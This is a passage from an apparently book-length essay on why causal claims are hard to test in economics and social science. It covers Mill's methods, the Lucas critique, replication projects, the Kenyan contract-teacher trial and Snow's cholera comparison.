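Suppose that a tariff lowers income by £5 a head in every country, and that countries tend to adopt one when their manufacturers are already rich and powerful. Without tariffs, these countries would have earned £60 a head and the others £45. The inquirer sees £55 against £45 and concludes that tariffs add £10, although they take away £5. (The figures are invented.)

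Mill claims slightly too much. He proves that two nations with different tariff laws must also differ in some other way, but not that this other difference affects their wealth. Parliaments sometimes decide a tariff by one or two votes, and a member may miss the vote because of a cold. The cold would then be a difference between the two nations, but it has nothing to do with industry. So the argument rules out nations that are perfectly alike and gives good reason to distrust most comparisons, but occasionally a policy may depend on something close to an accident.

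**The indirect method of difference.** The inquirer now compares one nation that has a tariff with two that don't, where the two have nothing else in common. Say that the protected nation has coal and good harbours. One free-trading nation has only the coal and the other only the harbours, and both are poorer. It seems that neither coal nor harbours can explain the protected nation's wealth, which leaves the tariff. Mill replies that the protected nation may be rich because it has both. Some invented figures show how:

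| Nation | From coal | From harbours | From the tariff | Total wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 10 | 10 | −5 | 15 |
| Free trade, coal only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Free trade, harbours only | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The protected nation is the richest of the three in spite of its tariff.

Suppose an inquirer using the method of agreement finds several prosperous nations with nothing else in common except a tariff. This would be strong evidence that the tariff made them prosperous if prosperity had only one possible cause, but it has many. One nation may have grown rich from mining and another from shipping, and the tariff may have helped neither.

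In an earlier chapter, Mill makes the same point about medicine. People recover from an illness with or without mercury, and so many other things affect their recovery that a small benefit from the drug can't be picked out. He allows an exception for remedies so powerful that they usually outweigh everything else, such as quinine and lime juice. He doesn't look for equally powerful causes in politics, though there are some. Germany in 1923, Hungary in 1946 and Zimbabwe in 2008 had very little in common, but in all three the government created money at enormous speed and prices soared. The method of agreement works quite well there. Mill's example, the effect of a tariff on wealth, is a harder case because the effect is much smaller, but most political disputes are about effects of that size.

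Under the method of concomitant variations, an inquirer checks whether a society's wealth rises and falls with its tariff. This would work if each cause had its own kind of effect, so that only tariffs changed wealth. But wealth also changes with harvests, inventions, wars and people's habits, and these affect one another, so wealth need not rise and fall with any single cause.

Under the method of residues, the investigator subtracts everything that known causes contribute to a nation's wealth and attributes the remainder to the tariff. Mill objects that the amounts to subtract can't come from comparing nations, since all the other methods have failed, so they must come from reasoning about how people behave. Someone who trusts such reasoning for all the other causes may as well apply it directly to tariffs, which is roughly the method Mill himself recommends. He adds that nobody can ever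 subtract the effects of every cause but one.

Economists still use residues, and the results support his view. To explain a nation's growth, they subtract what its additional workers and machines should have produced, and often attribute the rest to better technology. But the rest also includes the effects of every other cause and every error in the figures. For this reason the American economist Moses Abramovitz, who found in 1956 that it was very large, called it a measure of ignorance.

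### What makes nations hard to test

Mill's five failures come from several different obstacles, and removing one would leave the others in place.

There are too few countries to test every combination of circumstances that might affect wealth. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would combine in 1,024 ways, and there are only about 200 countries. The sled scientists had a dozen conditions to sort out, but they could run the sled as often as they liked.

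Small effects make the shortage worse. Suppose that a tariff changes growth by half a percentage point a year, enough to leave a country about 28 per cent richer or 22 per cent poorer after fifty years. Suppose too that growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of a significant result from n years in each of two otherwise identical countries, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors:

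0.5 = 2.8 × 2.5 × √(2/n)

This gives n = 392 for each country. At one observation a year, the two countries would have to keep their policies unchanged for almost four centuries. Forty countries on each side could supply as many observations in ten years, but only if each country's good and bad years were independent of the others', and they are not, because recessions spread from one country to another.

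Causes can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on the presence of another. Mill opposed tariffs in general, but he allowed in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that a temporary tariff might help a young nation establish an industry that suited it. A correct answer for one nation may therefore be wrong for another. Yet Mill also thought that social causes combine as forces do in mechanics, each adding its share to a total. If so, a tariff would have the same effect everywhere, and the only difficulty would be to isolate it.

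Countries also affect each other, unlike cylinders in separate furnaces. When one country raises its tariff, its neighbours sell less there and may raise their own tariffs in return, so the policy affects any neighbour used for comparison as well.

A society's conditions change while a policy is being tried. Mill thought that passing or repealing a particular law was the nearest thing to an experiment in politics, but that other circumstances would always have changed before the effect showed. The repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, is an example. Parliament voted for it three years after Mill's book appeared, and the duties fell in stages until 1849. During those years famine struck Ireland, investors poured money into railways, a financial crisis broke out in London, and prospectors found gold in California. Britain prospered in the 1850s, and free traders credited the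 repeal, but comparing Britain before and after can't separate the effect of repeal from the effects of the other events.

Repeated trials are also less practical on a society than on a metal. A smith who spoils a bar loses the price of the bar. If each trial of a trade policy took ten years, the 59 successes in a row needed to support a claim of 95 per cent reliability would take 590 years, and people would have to live with the effects of any failure in the meantime.

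Other experiments would be wrong under any circumstances. Bacon's test for a form requires taking the cause away as well as supplying it. Holst and Frölich learned what prevents scurvy by withholding fresh food from guinea pigs, but nobody may withhold food, schools or police from a city to learn what effect they have.

Mill was wrong, or at least is now out of date, in thinking that giving up our scruples about experimenting on nations would gain nothing. He wrote that even if people experimented on nations as freely as the French physiologist François Magendie did on dogs and rabbits, they would never make two cases identical in all respects but one. Holland's statistical solution doesn't need identical cases. If a world ruler tossed a coin to set each country's tariff, the tariff would no longer depend on the country's circumstances, and this would answer Mill's strongest objection. With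 only 200 countries, the ruler would get a rough answer, and trade between them would blur it, but it would be far better than any comparison Mill considered.

### People who react to what is known about them

People may change their behaviour when they learn about a policy or a finding, and the change can undo the regularity that researchers had observed. Steel hardens the same way whether or not metallurgists have published a paper on it.

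In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips showed that British wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar link between unemployment and inflation, the rate at which prices in general rise, and many concluded that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. This seemed right in the United States, where unemployment fell from 6.7 to 3.5 per cent between 1961 and 1969 while inflation rose from 1 to 5.5 per cent.

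The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why such a link could be real and still be useless to a government. A seller sees the price of his own goods rise. If people want more of what he sells, he should produce more, but if all prices are rising together, he gains nothing by it. He can't tell the two apart at once, so he compares the price with what he expected and treats part of the surprise as real demand. Adding up all the sellers, Lucas gets

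output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen relative to others, and θ is the share of a surprise they attribute to real demand.

Suppose that θ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, and that people expect 2 per cent inflation. If the government lets inflation rise to 5 per cent, output goes 0.9 per cent above normal. A statistician who studied such episodes would correctly find that each additional point of inflation went with 0.3 per cent more output. But if the government relied on this and held inflation at 5 per cent, people would come to expect 5. The bracket would then be zero, and output would return to normal while inflation stayed at 5 per cent.

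The share θ can also change. It equals τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expect. When θ is 0.5, the two variances are equal. If erratic policy then triples σ², θ falls to 0.25, because sellers have learned that a surprising price usually means inflation. The same three-point surprise now raises output by only 0.45 per cent.

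Economists call the general argument the Lucas critique. The relations they measure result from people's decisions, which depend partly on what people expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations and so changes the relations. Lucas adds that a model can therefore forecast the next few months well under the old policy and still be useless for predicting the effects of a new one.

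Lucas compares two tax credits for companies that buy machines. Firms expect one to be permanent, while the other comes and goes, lasting a year on average and then disappearing for five. By his rough calculation, the temporary credit stimulates investment about four and a half times as much, because firms hurry to buy while it lasts. Two countries could thus pass the same law and get very different results because their firms have different expectations about how long it will last, which nobody could learn from the statutes.

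By 1975 American unemployment was 8.5 per cent and inflation 9.1 per cent, a combination that the old link between the two did not allow for. This could have happened because people's expectations had caught up with inflation, but the price of oil had also roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, so once again too much had changed at once to separate the effects.

Lucas thought economists could still gain knowledge despite people's reactions. If a government follows a rule that everyone understands, those reactions should settle into a pattern that economists can study. He concluded that governments that want to predict what citizens will do "must take the latter into their confidence".

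### What happened to patterns in share prices

Investors have a stronger reason than most people to act on what researchers publish. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper imagined a forecast that shares would rise for three days and then fall. If people believed it, they would all sell on the third day, and the price would fall too early. He called this influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king whose father brought about his own death by trying to escape a prophecy.

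McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured something similar in real markets. Finance researchers had published many company traits that seemed to predict how shares would do in the following months. One is momentum, the tendency of shares that have done well lately to keep doing well. McLean and Pontiff collected 97 such traits from 80 studies and, for each, calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares predicted to do best and betting against the fifth predicted to do worst.

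This strategy earned an average of 0.582 per cent a month during the years the original researchers had studied, 0.402 per cent between the end of their data and publication, and 0.264 per cent after publication. In a regression that compared each trait with its own earlier record, the declines were 26 per cent before publication and 58 per cent after it.

The period before publication helps distinguish between the explanations. If the patterns had been pure luck, they should have vanished as soon as the original data ended. If they had been rewards for risk, which investors would go on demanding, publication shouldn't have affected them. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent fall before publication as the most that luck could explain, since some traders had probably seen early drafts. They attribute at least the remaining 32 points to investors who learned of the patterns and traded on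 them. Trading in the shares concerned also rose after publication, and the patterns weakened more where the shares were cheap to trade. The patterns did not disappear completely, presumably because trading on what remains costs too much or is too risky.

McLean and Pontiff's comparison has no control group of unpublished patterns. A computer can find plenty of these by trying thousands of combinations of figures from company accounts. Returns on them have also fallen to about half their original level in later years, nearly the same as for published patterns. Luck may therefore explain more of the decline than McLean and Pontiff allow, or traders may find the patterns without journals. Either way, it is safer to say that patterns in share prices weaken after people find them than to say that academic papers destroy them.

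### Popper's small experiments

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* against the idea that social science should discover the laws of history and predict its course. Some of his opponents held that the experimental method can't apply to society, because the same conditions never recur. Popper replied that people carry out social experiments all the time, as when a grocer opens a new shop, or when someone who queued for a theatre ticket learns to book ahead next time.

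Popper agreed that remaking a whole society at once teaches very little, because when everything changes together nobody can tell which change caused which effect. He therefore wanted governments to make small changes, compare the results with what they had expected, and correct their mistakes, an approach he called piecemeal social engineering.

To the objection that social conditions never recur, Popper replied that physicists were once no better off. They could not say in advance which conditions an experimenter had to reproduce, and found out by trying to repeat experiments and looking for the reason when one failed. The early history of silicon fits his description, as does Abbott's trouble with ritonavir. Two social situations will always differ in countless ways, but only trials can show which differences matter.

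Popper's examples refute Mill's claim that in social matters "we palpably never have the power of trying any" experiments. Popper is also more convincing about how alike two societies must be to be compared. Mill asked for two nations that agree "in every particular", but he did not ask chemists to record the positions of the planets. If slight experience can show that Jupiter is irrelevant to a chemical reaction, it might also show that a nation's taste in hats is irrelevant to its wealth. But the sled scientists learned what to ignore by running the sled until its speed settled down. There are enough grocers to do something similar for shops, but not enough nations to do it for trade policy.

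Mill's strongest point applies even to a grocer. He opens his shop where he expects customers, so if it does well, he can't tell how much of its success comes from how he runs it and how much from its location. Small trials also can't test causes that act only on a whole country. For example, a town that shares its currency with the rest of the nation can't try out a different rate of inflation.

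A government can try a tariff in one town, though, if it draws a customs border around the town. In 1980 China set up special economic zones in four coastal cities, where foreign companies paid lower taxes and could import machinery and materials free of duty. This was close to Popper's piecemeal engineering, and the government later extended many of the measures to other cities. Shenzhen, one of the four, grew from a largely rural county of some 300,000 people to a city of more than 17 million. But officials had put a zone there because it bordered Hong Kong, which had money and trading firms. Shantou, another of the four, had much the same privileges but no such neighbour, and it has grown far less.

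## Do effects found in experiments on people recur elsewhere?

Researchers who experiment on people can avoid the problem with Shenzhen, which officials chose as the site, by assigning treatments at random. Four cities are too few for random assignment to even out their differences, but a few hundred pupils, patients or schools may be enough.

### Groups that are alike on average

Suppose a school is thinking of giving some pupils extra tutoring. The table shows the mark that each of four pupils would get with a tutor and without one. Nobody could ever fill in both columns, for the reason Holland gave, but it helps to imagine that we can. (The figures are invented.)

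| Pupil | Mark without a tutor | Mark with a tutor | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 56 | +16 |
| Ben | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Carol | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Dan | 70 | 66 | −4 |

Tutoring raises marks by 5 on average. If the headteacher gives the tutor to the two weakest pupils, Ann and Ben, they will average 57 and the other two 65, and she will conclude that tutoring lowers marks by 8. She will make the same mistake every year, and with any number of pupils, as long as she gives the tutor to the weakest.

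Now suppose she draws two names from a hat to decide whom to tutor. There are six possible pairs, and they would give differences of −8, −2, 4, 6, 12 and 18. A single draw can mislead her as badly as choosing did, but the six differences average exactly 5, because every pupil is equally likely to end up in either group. Chance errors also shrink as the groups grow. If the school had 400 pupils, a hundred like each of these four, and she tutored a random half, the difference would fall between about 3.5 and 6.5 marks 95 per cent of the time.

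Random assignment therefore makes groups of people alike on average, even in ways that nobody has thought to measure, much as careful preparation makes steel cylinders alike. It also answers Mill's objection about tariffs, since nothing about a pupil affects which group she is assigned to.

The result is an average, and no pupil gains exactly 5 marks. Carol gains nothing and Dan loses 4. The difference between the groups would also average 5 if all four pupils had gained exactly 5 marks each. If the headteacher had recorded earlier marks, she could split the pupils by them and might find that weaker pupils gain more. She still couldn't show that Dan in particular would have done better without a tutor.

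### How often other researchers get the same result

A trial gives a result for one group of people at one time. To apply Bacon's criterion to it, other researchers have to repeat the procedure and see whether the effect appears again.

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 psychology studies that three journals had published in 2008. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), they reported that 97 of the original studies had found a significant effect and that only 36 per cent of those effects were significant, in the same direction, the second time. Effects in the repeat studies were on average about half as large as in the originals. The replicators themselves judged 39 per cent of the studies to have replicated. In 47 per cent of cases, the original estimate lay inside the new study's 95 per cent confidence interval.

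Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the repetitions were too different from the originals to count as replications. One original study asked students to imagine being called on by a professor, and the replicators gave the same task to people who had never been to college. Some failures may have come from differences like this, or from chance, since many of the new samples were not much larger than the old ones.

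In the Social Sciences Replication Project, Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with about five times as many participants on average, to reduce the role of chance. If an effect didn't appear at first, they added enough people to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting one half the original size. They found a significant effect in the original direction in 13 of the 21 experiments, or 62 per cent. In those 13 the effect was about three quarters of its original size, and in the other eight it was close to zero. The average across all 21, about half the original size, therefore combined effects that were real but exaggerated with effects that had probably never existed.

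Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) repeated 26 online experiments, chosen with the help of a betting market in which social scientists traded on which of 41 published results would recur. Fourteen of the 26 results (54 per cent) recurred. Ten of the twelve that traders thought most likely to recur did so, compared with four of the twelve they thought least likely. Informed readers can evidently tell quite a lot about a result's reliability before anyone repeats the study.

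The largest count comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA to assess the credibility of social and behavioural research. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. A claim succeeded if the new result was significant and had the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 55 per cent of the claims succeeded, as did 49 per cent of the papers when each paper was given equal weight. About 40 per cent of the papers showed no clear effect when replicated, and about 10 per cent showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

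Bad luck explains little here, though it often makes a repetition of the same size fail even when the effect is real. The samples were so large that, if the original estimates had been right, the typical replication would have had a 99.6 per cent chance of reaching significance. Many of the estimates were evidently too high. The median correlation, a measure of how closely two things vary together, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one thing that goes with the other, and it fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Some decline was certain because of the winner's curse, since the team picked only positive results.

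Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other tests of success, which gave success rates from 29 to 75 per cent. The most generous test pools the new data with the old, so the data behind the original claim also help to confirm it. The strictest requires the original estimate to lie within the confidence interval of the new one, so it also fails an effect that recurs at half its original size. "About half" is a fair summary, but the figure depends on how much of the original claim a replication has to confirm.

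People can also disagree about whether a study is a replication. Suppose a 2009 experiment on American voters used a picture of President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or, if the participants live in another country, that country's leader. The right choice depends on whether the original effect was specific to Obama or would occur with any president or any national leader, and the original study may not have settled this.

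The SCORE count is also only partly a test of Bacon's criterion. For 66 of the 164 papers, the replicators checked whether the same pattern appeared in existing data that the original authors had not used, so nobody brought about the supposed cause. The success rate was 51 per cent for these papers and 48 per cent for those where the replicators collected new data. But a pattern can recur in different sets of records because they share a confounder, as it can in repeated experiments.

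### Different answers from the same data

Researchers can also test a finding without collecting new data. They can rerun the original analysis to see whether it gives the published numbers, and analyse the same data in other reasonable ways to see whether the conclusion holds.

The Institute for Replication, an international network of researchers, tried to reproduce the results of 110 recent articles in economics and political science and tested whether they held under different analyses. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, report that they could reproduce the published results 85 per cent of the time. In the rest, data or code was missing, or the code didn't run or gave inconsistent results. When they changed the analysis, 72 per cent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. That share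 was lowest, at 45 per cent, when they measured the outcome differently, for instance by sorting it into categories.

These rates are probably at the high end, because the Institute chose journals that require authors to share their data and code. Teams with more coding experience also found fewer robust results, so more experienced checkers might have arrived at a figure below 72 per cent. Brodeur and colleagues also found that the published results cluster just past the threshold for statistical significance, while their own re-analyses do not. This suggests that authors or editors favoured versions of an analysis that happened to cross it.

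Honest researchers with no stake in the answer also disagree. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to show a red card to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty of the teams found a statistically significant tendency to do so. The teams' estimates of a dark-skinned player's odds of getting a red card ranged from slightly lower than a light-skinned player's to nearly three times as high.

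That question may have been unusually open to interpretation, so Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a broader sample of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently re-analysed one claim from each study, using the original data and their own judgement. Of the 504 re-analyses, 74 per cent reached the original conclusion, 24 per cent found no clear effect and 2 per cent found the opposite. In 34 of the 100 studies, all the analysts upheld the original claim. If every re-analysis had the same 74 per cent chance of upholding the claim, five analysts would all do so only 22 per cent of the time. Disagreement is therefore probably concentrated in some studies, while the conclusions of others are fairly unlikely to change with the analyst.

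Neither the analysts' self-rated expertise nor the size of the dataset made a visible difference, but the type of study did seem to matter. Nearly half of the claims from experiments survived every re-analysis, compared with fewer than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. An experimenter who assigns people at random and measures one outcome leaves the analyst fewer choices.

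In *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, Spescha explains why results vary so much in this kind of work. An analyst has to decide which people to exclude, how to define the outcome, which other influences to adjust for and which statistical model to use. A physicist can check a thermometer in melting ice, but an analyst has no dataset with a known true effect on which to test these choices. Simulated data helps only if the simulation resembles the real world, which is usually in doubt. Theory doesn't settle the choices either, because a typical claim in social science is a short sentence that many different calculations fit.

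Repeating an analysis also differs from repeating an experiment. When a chemist runs an experiment again, she gets new data, and errors due to chance tend to average out. An analyst who runs another calculation on the same dataset has no new data, but has another opportunity to mistake noise for an effect. If there is no effect, each analysis has a 5 per cent chance of giving a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level, so twenty independent analyses have a 64 per cent chance of giving at least one. Analyses of a single dataset are not independent, so the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5 per cent. Someone who tries many analyses and reports only the significant one makes a false finding much more likely, perhaps without realising it.

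Huntington-Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to find where the disagreement comes from by restricting the analysts' choices in steps. They asked 146 teams to estimate three times how an American immigration policy affected employment. The first time, the teams mostly chose their own methods, and the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. The second time, all teams had instructions to use the same research design, but the spread rose to 4.0 points, largely because many teams departed from the instructions. The third time, they also received cleaned data, and the spread fell to 2.4 points. Routine decisions about preparing the data, which articles seldom describe in full, mattered at least as much as the choice of design.

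When analysts all clean their data in the same way, their answers come closer together, much as the sled's speed settled down once scientists had fixed one condition after another. But the sled has a real speed that anyone can measure again, while the analysts' answers would come closer together even if they all cleaned the data in the wrong way.

Researchers can publish their plan before they see the data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. Aczel and colleagues expect this to reduce exaggeration but not disagreement, since two people could still publish different but equally sensible plans. Spescha recommends reporting the results of many reasonable analyses side by side. Experiments on people similarly need to be run with several reasonable designs, since experimenters choose the wording of instructions, the task and the setting. Spescha cites a comparison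 in which varying the design changed results about as much as varying the analysis.

### The Kenyan contract teachers

Even when an experiment is well designed, carefully analysed and correct, the effect may not appear in a new place or under a new organiser. Applying a causal finding from one setting to another is called transport. A trial in Kenya shows how it can fail.

Kenya abolished fees in government primary schools in 2003, and by 2011 it was about 61,000 teachers short of its target. Civil service teachers earned about $261 a month and were hard to dismiss, and about a quarter of them were absent on a typical day. Contract teachers looked like a cheap remedy. A school would hire a qualified teacher for a fixed term at much lower pay and renew the contract only if the teacher did well. Earlier trials run by charities in western Kenya and by researchers in India had found clear gains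 in pupils' test scores.

In 2009 the Kenyan government announced that it would pay for contract teachers across the country. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that served as the programme's pilot. The researchers chose 192 schools across all eight provinces and grouped them into threes, matching the schools in each as closely as possible. In each three, they randomly assigned one school to get no extra teacher, one to get a contract teacher through the Ministry of Education, and one to get a contract teacher through the Kenyan branch of the charity World Vision. The contracts had the same terms. The teachers started in June 2010, and the researchers tested pupils in English and maths seventeen months later.

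The table gives the effect of each version, in standard deviations of the pupils' scores, compared with schools that got no teacher.

| How the researchers compared the schools | World Vision's teachers | The Ministry's teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores alone | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Adjusted for each school's scores before the trial | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Change within each school over time | 0.18 | −0.02 |

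A gain of 0.18 standard deviations would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Bold and colleagues prefer the figures adjusted for pupils' earlier scores, which show a gain under World Vision and none under the Ministry. On final scores alone, the two versions have nearly equal effects, and neither effect differs significantly from zero. The adjustment matters because pupils in the Ministry's schools happened to score higher before the trial. Random assignment can produce such an imbalance, since it makes groups alike only on average over many draws. Adjusting for it is the usual remedy and probably the right one here, since the draw took place in front of the researchers and nobody else had seen the earlier scores. But the conclusion depends on the adjustment, so it is less secure than a summary such as "the charity's version worked and the government's didn't"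 implies.

If the gap is real, the contract's wording can't explain it. Bold and colleagues looked for other differences. The Ministry's teachers were, if anything, better educated, and schools in both groups put their teachers in the right classes. But the Ministry made fewer visits to check on its schools and paid its teachers later. Its salaries were three months late on average, compared with two months for World Vision, and scores rose less where the delays were longer.

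Politics probably mattered more. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The teachers' union took the government to court and organised strikes, and in September 2011 the government gave in and made all 18,000 permanent civil servants. The settlement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 per cent of the Ministry's teachers believed that the union had represented their interests, against 15 per cent of World Vision's. Pupils of the Ministry's teachers gained less if their teacher had met union representatives or worked alongside one of the 18,000. There was no such pattern among World Vision's teachers.

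This suggests that a short contract makes a teacher work harder only if she believes she will lose her job for poor work. A teacher who expects the government to make her permanent anyway has no such reason, even with an identically worded contract. The researchers estimate that the political reaction accounts for about half the gap. They are less certain of this than of the scores, because they did not randomly assign contact with the union.

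The employer's threat not to renew contracts was believable throughout the earlier trials, so nobody could have seen from them that the effect depended on it. Comparing struck and unstruck matches likewise doesn't show that a flame needs oxygen, because both have it.

The researchers had also tried several kinds of contract. The largest gains, about 0.4 standard deviations, came where teachers had higher pay and the school's committee of parents and staff had been trained to supervise them. Each combination covered only a few schools, so these figures are rough. In the national programme, the government kept the higher pay but dropped the training, which was close to the combination that had done worst in the trial.

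### What worked there and what will work here

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton think people expect far too much of randomised controlled trials. In *The Limitations of Randomised Controlled Trials* (2016), they accept that a good trial gives a credible estimate of the average effect in the population it studied, but they call a treatment's success in one situation "exceedingly weak evidence that it will work in the same way elsewhere".

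The four pupils show why, even if nothing about the tutoring changes. Suppose that another school has the same four types of pupil but that seven in ten are like Dan, with one in ten like each of the others. Its average effect is each type's share multiplied by that type's effect, added together:

0.1 × 16 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.7 × (−4) = −0.4

Tutoring has the same effect on each kind of pupil in both schools, but because the schools have different mixes of pupils, it raises average marks by 5 in the first and slightly lowers them in the second. Repeating the trial a hundred times in the first school would make the figure of 5 more certain but no more useful to the second.

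If the first school had reported the effect separately for pupils with low and high earlier marks, the second could have worked out the average effect on its own pupils. But this only works if researchers know which differences matter and have measured them. It would not have helped in Kenya, where the pupils were similar but the teachers believed different things about their employer.

In the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned thousands of young children to small classes of 13 to 17 pupils or ordinary ones of 22 to 25, and those in small classes learned noticeably more. In 1996, California began paying schools to reduce classes for young children from about thirty pupils to twenty, but the gains were small and hard to detect. The whole state needed new teachers and classrooms at once, so schools hired many people who were not fully qualified and turned other rooms into classrooms. Tennessee's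 experiment had used too few schools to cause a teacher shortage, and its small classes worked partly because most other classes stayed large.

Deaton and Cartwright (2017), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, argue that trials can contribute to general knowledge when they are combined with theory and other methods in a larger programme that aims to discover "not 'what works,' but why things work". Bacon made a similar complaint about a man who knows the cause of whiteness only in certain materials. If we know only that contract teachers raised scores in western Kenya, we can only hope for the same result elsewhere. If we also know that the teachers raised scores because they feared losing their jobs, we can ask whether teachers in the new place would have the same fear.

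Defenders of trials can fairly answer that all evidence about people has this problem. An observational study in one country is no easier to apply in another, and it also leaves us less sure of what happened in the first. Bold and colleagues point out that a trial revealed the difference between the Ministry and World Vision, and argue that researchers can use trials to find out what stops an effect from spreading. The important question is then whether anyone has managed to reproduce an effect in a new setting, and how.

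### Six countries and one programme

BRAC, a large Bangladeshi charity, designed a programme for people too poor to benefit from ordinary small loans. Each household gets something it can earn a living from, usually livestock, and training in how to look after it. It also gets regular home visits, help with saving, advice on health and, for some months, a small allowance of food or cash so that it doesn't have to sell or eat the animals.

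Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2015), in *A Multifaceted Program Causes Lasting Progress for the Very Poor*, tested an antipoverty programme with about 10,500 households in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. In each country, local organisations adapted and ran the programme, and the researchers assigned households at random. A year after the programme ended, participating households were spending roughly 5 per cent more than the others, and they had more assets and more income from their own work. The researchers judged that the benefits outweighed the costs in every country except Honduras, where many households had chosen to receive chickens and a large number of the birds died of disease.

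The six-country trials are good evidence that the effect can recur when the continent, language and organiser change. They are weaker evidence that a government could produce it, because most of the organisations were charities with experienced staff. In the Kenyan trial, the employer changed but the country did not, and the effect seems to have disappeared.

The programme may also have carried over well because it supplies many of the conditions it needs. Giving a family a cow does little good if they must sell it to buy food or don't know how to keep it healthy. The allowance and the training deal with both problems in advance. The success of the contract teachers, however, depended on a condition that nobody had written into the programme and that the government could unintentionally destroy.

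### Teaching at the Right Level

The Indian charity Pratham took an idea into government schools and needed more than ten years to do it. Many Indian children fall behind in their first years at school and never catch up, because teachers keep to the syllabus for their grade. Pratham groups children by what they can already do and teaches them basic reading and arithmetic from there. The approach is now called Teaching at the Right Level. Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2017), in *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies*, describe how they tested one version after another with random assignment:

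- In Mumbai and Vadodara, from 2001, Pratham paid young women from the neighbourhood to take the weakest pupils out of class for two hours a day. Scores rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the first year and 0.28 in the second.
- In rural Uttar Pradesh, volunteers held reading classes outside school. The children who came learned a great deal, but fewer than one in ten came.
- In Bihar and Uttarakhand, the researchers tried the government's own teachers. In a summer camp where they had nothing else to teach, the method worked. During the school year, giving teachers the materials made no difference, and nor did training them as well, because they went back to the syllabus. Adding volunteers helped in Bihar. In Uttarakhand it didn't, because schools used the volunteers as ordinary teachers.
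- In Haryana, the government set aside an hour a day for the method and regrouped children by level for that hour. It also had its own supervisors practise the teaching before they oversaw it. Reading and writing scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations.
- Back in Uttar Pradesh, where the school system was weaker, Pratham's staff ran short, intensive camps in the schools, fifty days in all. Scores rose by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

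The failures were informative because the researchers could tell what had gone wrong. The summer camp showed that government teachers were able to use the method, so something about the school year had to explain why it had no effect then. The Haryana version addressed this by giving the method its own hour. Popper recommended this procedure for finding out which social conditions matter.

The Kenyan government did not have time to do this. Under pressure from politicians, it hired its 18,000 teachers before the pilot had produced any results, and it could not have known that the training it left out was probably one of the parts that mattered. Contract teaching is also harder to supervise than Pratham's method. Pratham's method needs teachers to do something specific for an hour, and a supervisor can watch them do it. Contract teaching depends on what a teacher expects to happen to her in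 two years' time, which a supervisor can't see and a court case or a strike can change.

Even when an effect recurs, its size may not carry over. In the Indian series, the gain in Uttar Pradesh was more than four times that in Haryana, although both trials were sound and used the same idea. A state that adopts Teaching at the Right Level today has good reason to expect some improvement, provided it protects the time for it and supervises the teachers. It has much less reason to expect an improvement of any particular size until it has tried the method in its own schools.

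## How are causes established in history, where nothing can be rerun?

A state can test a teaching method in a few schools first. Nobody can do that with an epidemic, a merger of two countries or a war that is already over. People who study such events look for a substitute for the missing comparison. The best substitute is a natural experiment, an event nobody staged for research that exposes some cases and not others to a cause, nearly as if by chance.

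### Two water companies in one street

Cholera struck London in 1832, 1849, 1853 and 1854. Many doctors blamed foul air, and the statistician William Farr had found that more people died of it in low-lying districts than in higher ones. The physician John Snow thought that people caught cholera by swallowing something from earlier patients, usually in drinking water. Farr's pattern fitted Snow's theory too, since the low districts near the river also had the dirtiest water. Height, air and water varied together, so comparing districts could not separate their effects.

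Snow explained in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855) how a commercial rivalry made a better comparison possible. The Lambeth Company and the Southwark and Vauxhall Company had competed for customers in south London for years and had laid pipes down the same streets. In 1849 both supplied filthy water from the Thames. In 1852 Lambeth moved its waterworks upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, while its rival went on pumping at Battersea.

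Snow's case that the households were comparable depends on how each house got its supplier. An owner or occupier chose a company when the two were competing and neither had clean water, so the choice can't have depended on whose water would be safer in 1854. Each company served rich and poor, and a house often had a different supplier from the houses on either side. Neighbours also lived at the same height and breathed the same air, so Farr's explanation couldn't account for differences between them. Snow wrote that some 300,000 people fell into the two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge".

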